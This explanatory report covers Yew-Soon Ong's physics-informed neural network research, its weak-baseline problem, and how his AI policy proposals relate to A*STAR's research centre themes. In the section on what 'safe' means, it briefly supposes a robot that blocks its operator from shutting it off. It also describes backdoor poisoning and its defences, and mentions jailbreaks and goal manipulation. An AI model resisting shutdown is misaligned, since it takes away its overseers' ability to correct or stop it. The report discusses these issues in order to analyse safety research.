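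It is less clear how much of the gain comes from evolution. On the projectile problem, the team applied the least-squares step to conventionally trained PINNs, and the best error fell from 1.3 to 0.000008. Least squares therefore accounted for most of the improvement there, though the evolved network was still several hundred times more accurate. On convection-diffusion, the same step didn't help conventional networks, so the evolved settings seem to have mattered more.

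The results also depend on the training equations and on chance. A network evolved only on low-frequency Helmholtz problems did badly on high-frequency ones. On the family of linear equations, the average error varied by a factor of about 100 across five runs of evolution.

*Newton-PINet* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, drops evolution. It keeps the least-squares step but trains the hidden layers by gradient descent. The team, from Tianjin University and A*STAR, includes Wong and two of his co-authors on the Baldwinian paper, but not Ong. They argue that the earlier network's single hidden layer limits it on nonlinear equations and that its repeated estimates converge slowly.

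Fan and colleagues instead use Newton's method, which also takes into account the slope of the nonlinear term. For the simple equation u + u²/2 = 3/2, whose positive solution is 1, the older procedure starting from 0 gives successive estimates of 1.5, 0.857 and 1.05. Newton's method gives 1.5, 1.05 and 1.0006. On a hard reaction-diffusion problem, they report errors up to 1,000 times smaller than those of recent neural solvers, after about five minutes of training compared with hours for the others.

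For nonlinear equations at least, the least-squares step may outlast the evolutionary part, which is closer to Ong's speciality. But Ong hasn't abandoned the evolutionary approach. He co-wrote a survey of it that a magazine published in February 2026 (Wong, Gupta et al., 2026).

### The missing comparison with numerical solvers

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough network with a slow, precise solver, although the solver would also run faster at lower precision. Others used an inefficient solver. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better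 in seven.

McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of that count because standard solvers were already known to be much faster at solving a fully specified equation. In a separate random sample of 60 PINN papers on fluids, only seven reported how the network's efficiency compared with a standard solver's. PINNs have had some success on inverse problems, but McGreivy and Hakim doubt that PINNs outperform the alternatives there either.

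Wong and Ong's papers avoid the problem of weak baselines because their main comparisons are between neural networks, and they don't claim to beat a standard solver. They therefore don't show whether an engineer should use these networks instead of a standard solver. The transfer paper acknowledges that classical methods may solve convection-diffusion faster, but notes that they can fail at high flow speeds on an unsuitable grid. The Baldwinian paper doesn't time a standard solver for comparison. It cites two studies as evidence that similar least-squares methods can compete with standard ones, but one of these, by Dong and Li, appears to be on McGreivy and Hakim's list of papers with weak baselines.

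The missing figure, the time a standard solver needs for the same accuracy, could decide whether the Baldwinian method is useful. On diffusion-reaction, evolving the network took 640 seconds, and solving each new equation took 0.58 seconds. If a standard solver needed one second per equation, the network would save time only after about 1,500 equations. If the solver needed half a second, the network would never save time. Half a second is quite possible, because the test grid has only 16,384 points, which is small for a modern solver.

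Raissi himself has turned to conventional solvers. In *NewPINNs*, Chandran, Makki and Raissi (2026) list difficult training, sensitivity to the weights in the loss, and poor results on some nonlinear equations among the known failings of PINNs. In their method, the network outputs a state, a conventional solver advances it, and training reduces the difference between the two states. This may make training more reliable, but the method no longer avoids the need for a solver.

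### Singapore's AI-for-Science programme

Singapore announced a national AI-for-Science programme in October 2024, with S$120 million from the National Research Foundation. The first eight projects became public on 16 June 2026, according to *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* (Lee, 2026) in the *Straits Times*. The article gives the most space to a S$10 million laboratory, run by NUS and the University of Toronto, that will use AI and rapid experiments to learn how to manufacture new materials. Other projects aim to design mRNA vaccines, predict disease from blood counts, and check AI-generated code.

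A*STAR is working with Imperial College London's Singapore centre on an AI system to find better catalysts by picking out the most promising candidates. They aim to cut the time and cost of discovery by nearly five times. As described, the system is closer to the surrogate-assisted search of Ong's early career than to physics-informed networks.

No known source names Ong as a participant in the programme. The evidence is limited because Lee lists the institutions behind the projects, including NTU and A*STAR, but not the scientists leading them. Ong advised the National Research Foundation on the digital economy, but this doesn't show that he helped design or select these projects.

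## How Ong's proposals compare with A*STAR's AI priorities

Ong led an earlier study for the National Research Foundation on which AI research Singapore should support. The team worked on it from August 2021 to January 2023, and A*STAR founded CFAR during that time. Some of the study's ideas go back to an article that Ong co-wrote in December 2018, five months before he became A*STAR's Chief AI Scientist. Parts of both the study and the article resemble CFAR's research themes, but the resemblance has several possible explanations.

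### The five aims of AIR5

The 2018 article is short and reports no experiments. Ong and Gupta (2018), in *AIR5*, proposed five aims for AI research:

- Rationalizability: people can interpret a system's decisions, and the system indicates how uncertain it is.
- Resilience: the system stays accurate when someone tampers with its inputs or training data.
- Reproducibility: other researchers can repeat published results.
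- Realism: the system recognises and expresses emotions, and draws on human judgement.
- Responsibility: the system behaves ethically.

Their example for rationalizability is a program that learned from medical records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent such patients to intensive care, where they were treated more aggressively. A doctor who followed the rule might have sent them home. The researchers spotted the mistake because they could read this program's rules, whereas a neural network could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

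To make results reproducible, Ong and Gupta recommended publishing code and data, and automating the choice of hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training. They suggested that a program could reuse settings from related problems, an approach from their own field, transfer optimisation. Automation is the weaker proposal because, although an automatic search may find good settings, another team still needs the code and data to repeat the result.

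Their discussion of responsibility was mostly questions, such as how much private data an AI system should have access to, and how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. They wanted computer scientists to work on the answers with lawyers, political scientists and ethicists.

### The New Foundations study

Ong's national study team included seven other researchers, from four universities and A*STAR, and an A*STAR official. In *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (National Research Foundation, Singapore, 2023), they proposed four foundations for Singapore's research:

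- Responsible AI: people take responsibility for how they use AI and build it around human values.
- Sustainable AI: AI keeps advancing without needing ever more data and computing power. The team also included the use of AI for environmental and social goals.
- Rationalizable AI: people can follow a system's reasoning, including causes and effects.
- Synergistic AI: AI components work together and with people, each making up for the others' weaknesses.

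A*STAR took rationalizability directly from AIR5. It made resilience and ethics parts of responsible AI and included some of realism in synergistic AI. It no longer listed reproducibility separately, and it added sustainability.

The team's case for more work on responsible AI rests partly on a faulty statistic. They wrote that 47% of AI articles worldwide were related to responsible AI, against 9% in Singapore. But counts in the same paragraph indicate that these percentages match the share of responsible AI articles that had it as their main topic (70 of 150 worldwide and 9 of 103 in Singapore), not responsible AI's share of all AI research. The two searches also appear to have used different criteria, because otherwise Singapore would have produced about two-thirds of the world's articles on responsible AI.

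On computing, the team advised Singapore to consider "investing big" in the short term to attract researchers who want to run large experiments. For the long term, the team recommended funding the basic science of models that need much less computing power and are also safe, resilient and rationalizable. This is a sensible hedge, but the two aims may compete for money, and researchers who come for the large computers may want to keep using them.

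Two of the study's ten topics belong to Ong's field. One is transfer and multitasking in optimisation, which the team considered essential to sustainable AI where each evaluation is expensive. They cited a case in which it cut the computing costs of designing composite materials by over 30%. They also conceded that evolutionary algorithms are usually unsuitable when the budget covers only a hundred or so evaluations, and that Bayesian optimisation, which relies on a surrogate model, works better there. The chapter covers negative transfer but not critics' 2021 objection that a good single-task algorithm may beat the multitask ones.

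A more ambitious proposal in the same chapter is to use one multitask search to compress a large AI model into many small ones, each specialised for a different task or user. The team proposed this because configuring and training a large model can, by one estimate, emit 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, nearly five times a car's lifetime emissions. The small models would use less energy to run, but somebody would still have to train the large model first, so the proposal wouldn't avoid those emissions.

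A chapter on transfer in machine learning covers risks that the optimisation chapter leaves out. A model trained on confidential data can leak some of that data to whoever reuses the model, and may also pass on its biases.

The other topic from Ong's field is artificial evolution. The team wanted to combine evolution across generations with learning during a "lifetime", as the Baldwinian neural networks do for physical equations. Their main application was robots. For example, an algorithm might give one simulated robot longer legs than another, let both practise walking, and score them only afterwards. Over many generations, this favours bodies that make learning easier. The team recommended simulation partly because untrained robots can do damage in the real world.

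Singapore has a strong record in both topics, so their inclusion is defensible. Still, Ong was hardly a disinterested judge of them.

### CFAR's themes and the merger

A*STAR officially opened CFAR on 7 December 2022, with Ong and Tsang present, and announced three research areas. Artificial general intelligence meant models that combine abilities such as recognition and reasoning, and that cope with unexpected situations. Resilient and safe AI covered models that can recover when their data changes. Sustainable AI covered reducing the energy and data that AI needs, and using AI on environmental problems.

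By May 2024, the menu on A*STAR's *Features* page for CFAR also listed "AI for Science" and "Theory and Optimisation in AI". In 2026, A*STAR gives four themes:

- Agentic Super Intelligence: AI agents that learn, reason, work together and keep improving.
- AI for Transdisciplinary Science: models that help to explain and predict complex phenomena.
- Ethical and Trustworthy AI: safe and transparent systems that act responsibly.
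- Optimisation in AI: better methods for making decisions from data.

A*STAR's *Agentic Super Intelligence (ASI)* presents superintelligence as a direction, not something already achieved, and says that the agency's agents should remain controllable as they improve. A 2026 job advertisement, A*STAR's *Scientist, Centre for Frontier AI Research, IAIC*, describes the work in more practical terms. The scientist will develop agents that plan over long periods, use software tools, coordinate with other agents and learn from the results.

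Sustainable AI no longer has its own theme at CFAR, but A*STAR hasn't dropped the subject. In a December 2025 speech, *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade* (Tan, 2025), the agency's chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan, included "compute-efficient architectures" in plans for a new computing institute, IAIC. He wanted AI, data and computing "under one roof", and listed physics-informed AI among the methods that would speed up research. A*STAR formed IAIC in July 2026 by merging the Institute for Infocomm Research with the Institute of High Performance Computing, where much of the work on physics-informed networks took place.

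Safety work is spread across IAIC, which now includes CFAR as one of its centres. CFAR studies safety under Ethical and Trustworthy AI, while a separate Safety & Security group does applied work. According to A*STAR's *Research Capabilities*, this group covers AI safety, governance frameworks and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also works on cybersecurity, mobile networks, drones, scams and misinformation. Another IAIC centre works on online safety.

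### What "safe" means

A delivery robot might drive past a stop sign because someone has put stickers on it. Another might read every sign correctly but block its operator from switching it off, because it couldn't then finish its deliveries. Training on altered signs should help the first robot, but wouldn't stop the second from resisting shutdown.

Ong's two texts deal mainly with problems like the one Ong and Gupta describe in AIR5, where black and white stickers in a real experiment made a program classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They mention robots taking over the world only as a "dystopian" scenario that people often discuss. They respond to it with machine ethics and mention Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, but they don't consider how to control a machine that disregards its rules.

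The National Research Foundation study defines safe AI as AI that preserves privacy, data security and confidentiality. Its safety chapter uses the word more broadly, and names altered inputs and poisoned training data as two pressing threats to the safety of neural networks. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's secret signal. Developers can counter this by filtering out training examples with unusual statistics, or by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean data, since the backdoor may depend on them. They can defend against altered inputs by generating such inputs themselves and training the model on them. The team expected attackers and defenders to keep countering each other's methods for a long time. The chapter also covers ethics, chiefly unfair treatment by race or gender.

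Ong's team named AI "redesigning itself uncontrollably" as a risk and wanted AI to be "aligned with human values". But their safety chapter proposes no research on detecting unintended goals or controlling a system that resists correction. It comes closest when it cites another source's finding that a 60–40 partnership between humans and AI seems best because it leaves humans with more control. The chapter doesn't explain how to measure those shares.

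CFAR's original definition was no wider. A*STAR's *Resilient & Safe AI* defines a safe model as one that withstands changes in its data, whether from an attack or a new environment, and a resilient model as one that recovers after failing. The researchers also wanted models to be explainable so engineers could build in safeguards.

CFAR's work on general intelligence aimed at much more autonomous systems. A*STAR's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists the autonomy to "set their own goals" among the abilities of such agents. The page also features MermaidFlow, a 2025 project on "safety-constrained" evolution, which represents an agent's plan as a diagram of connected steps and improves it with an evolutionary algorithm. A compiler checks each diagram and rejects invalid ones, such as one with a step that leads nowhere. A*STAR reports strong results on mathematics and programming tests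 with a small language model, at a cost of a few dollars. These checks make plans more reliable, but "safety" here means that a plan is correctly formed, and such a plan can still do harm.

The 2026 theme comes much closer to the off-switch problem. In A*STAR's *Ethical and Trustworthy AI*, researchers ask what values a system has learned and how to infer them from its internal workings and its behaviour over many steps. They also plan safeguards for agents, such as requiring permission for some actions and making actions reversible. They want to detect "goal manipulation", but they list it with jailbreaks, which suggests that they mainly mean manipulation by outsiders. Human control is an explicit aim. These are research questions and plans, so it is too early to judge how well the methods work.

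### How much influence Ong had

The table compares the two texts with CFAR's themes, in order of date.

| Subject | AIR5, December 2018 | CFAR's opening, December 2022 | New Foundations, January 2023 | CFAR in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining decisions | Rationalizability | Part of resilient and safe AI | Rationalizable AI | Part of ethical and trustworthy AI |
| Attacks and poisoned data | Resilience | Resilient and safe AI | Part of responsible AI | Part of ethical and trustworthy AI |
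| Ethics | Responsibility | No theme | Responsible AI | Ethical and trustworthy AI |
| Less data and computing | No aim | Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI | No theme |
| Working with people | Part of realism | No theme | Synergistic AI | Part of two themes |
| Reproducibility | Reproducibility | No theme | No foundation | No theme |
| General intelligence | No aim | Artificial general intelligence | Part of synergistic AI | Agentic super intelligence |
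| Optimisation | Part of reproducibility | No theme | Two of ten topics | Optimisation in AI |

Ong probably had a real part in founding CFAR. A*STAR credited him in its notice of congratulation, and his study team described CFAR as led by two fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, probably Ong and Tsang, who both hold that title. Six of the seven panellists at the opening symposium came from the institute's society for computational intelligence, Ong's own field, which includes evolutionary algorithms, though a guest list is weak evidence about research policy.

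The themes are harder to trace to Ong. A*STAR announced the original three about five weeks before the date on the New Foundations study, but the study team had been working for over a year by then, so either could have influenced the other. The two projects also had people in common. Cheston Tan, a member of the study team, worked at CFAR and now heads IAIC's robotics research. Tan Puay Han, the A*STAR official on the team, now heads strategic planning at IAIC. They may have brought Ong's ideas to the agency or the agency's ideas to the study.

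CFAR's wording is evidence against direct borrowing from Ong. "Rationalizable", the most distinctive term in both of Ong's texts, doesn't appear in the names of CFAR's themes. CFAR also used "safe" for the ability to withstand an attack, which Ong's texts call "resilient", and used "resilient" for recovery afterwards. If CFAR's planners had worked from Ong's definitions, they would probably have used the words the same way. The aims that CFAR shared with Ong were also common elsewhere. Governments and technology companies had already published principles for responsible AI, and explainability was a growing field worldwide.

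The later additions fit Ong's influence better. In January 2023 the study team recommended AI for scientific discovery and argued that Singapore should support search and optimisation methods alongside deep learning. CFAR had themes for both by May 2024, five months before Singapore announced its national AI-for-Science programme. The optimisation theme is stronger evidence of Ong's influence because optimisation is his speciality, whereas interest in AI for science was spreading widely. But CFAR was already publicising an award for evolutionary computation in 2022, so the new theme may just be a name for work its researchers were already doing.

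On sustainability, CFAR and Ong's team drew on the same outside evidence. A*STAR's *Research Focus* page on the subject uses the same estimate of carbon emissions, taken from a paper by Strubell and colleagues. According to Ong's team, AI Singapore, the national programme, was already funding research on "resource-efficient AI" before the study came out. Ong sat on a committee there, so the funding doesn't rule out an earlier influence from him.

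The clearest trace of the study is outside A*STAR. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* repeats the study's phrase about the "growing reliance on data, compute and other limited resources". The article mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so it is later than the study, and its author had probably read the study or helped to write it. In January 2026, the government made resource-efficient AI one of four priorities for its new research centres, as The Star reported in *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026). The minister, Josephine Teo, justified the choice by the energy and water that AI consumes and by Singapore's dense concentration of data centres, which would have been reason enough without the study.

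Neither text had much influence on CFAR's largest change, from general intelligence to self-improving agents. AI companies and laboratories around the world were moving towards agents at the same time, and Tsang was running the centre. Ong hadn't proposed the change as a priority in writing, but may have supported it as CFAR's adviser.
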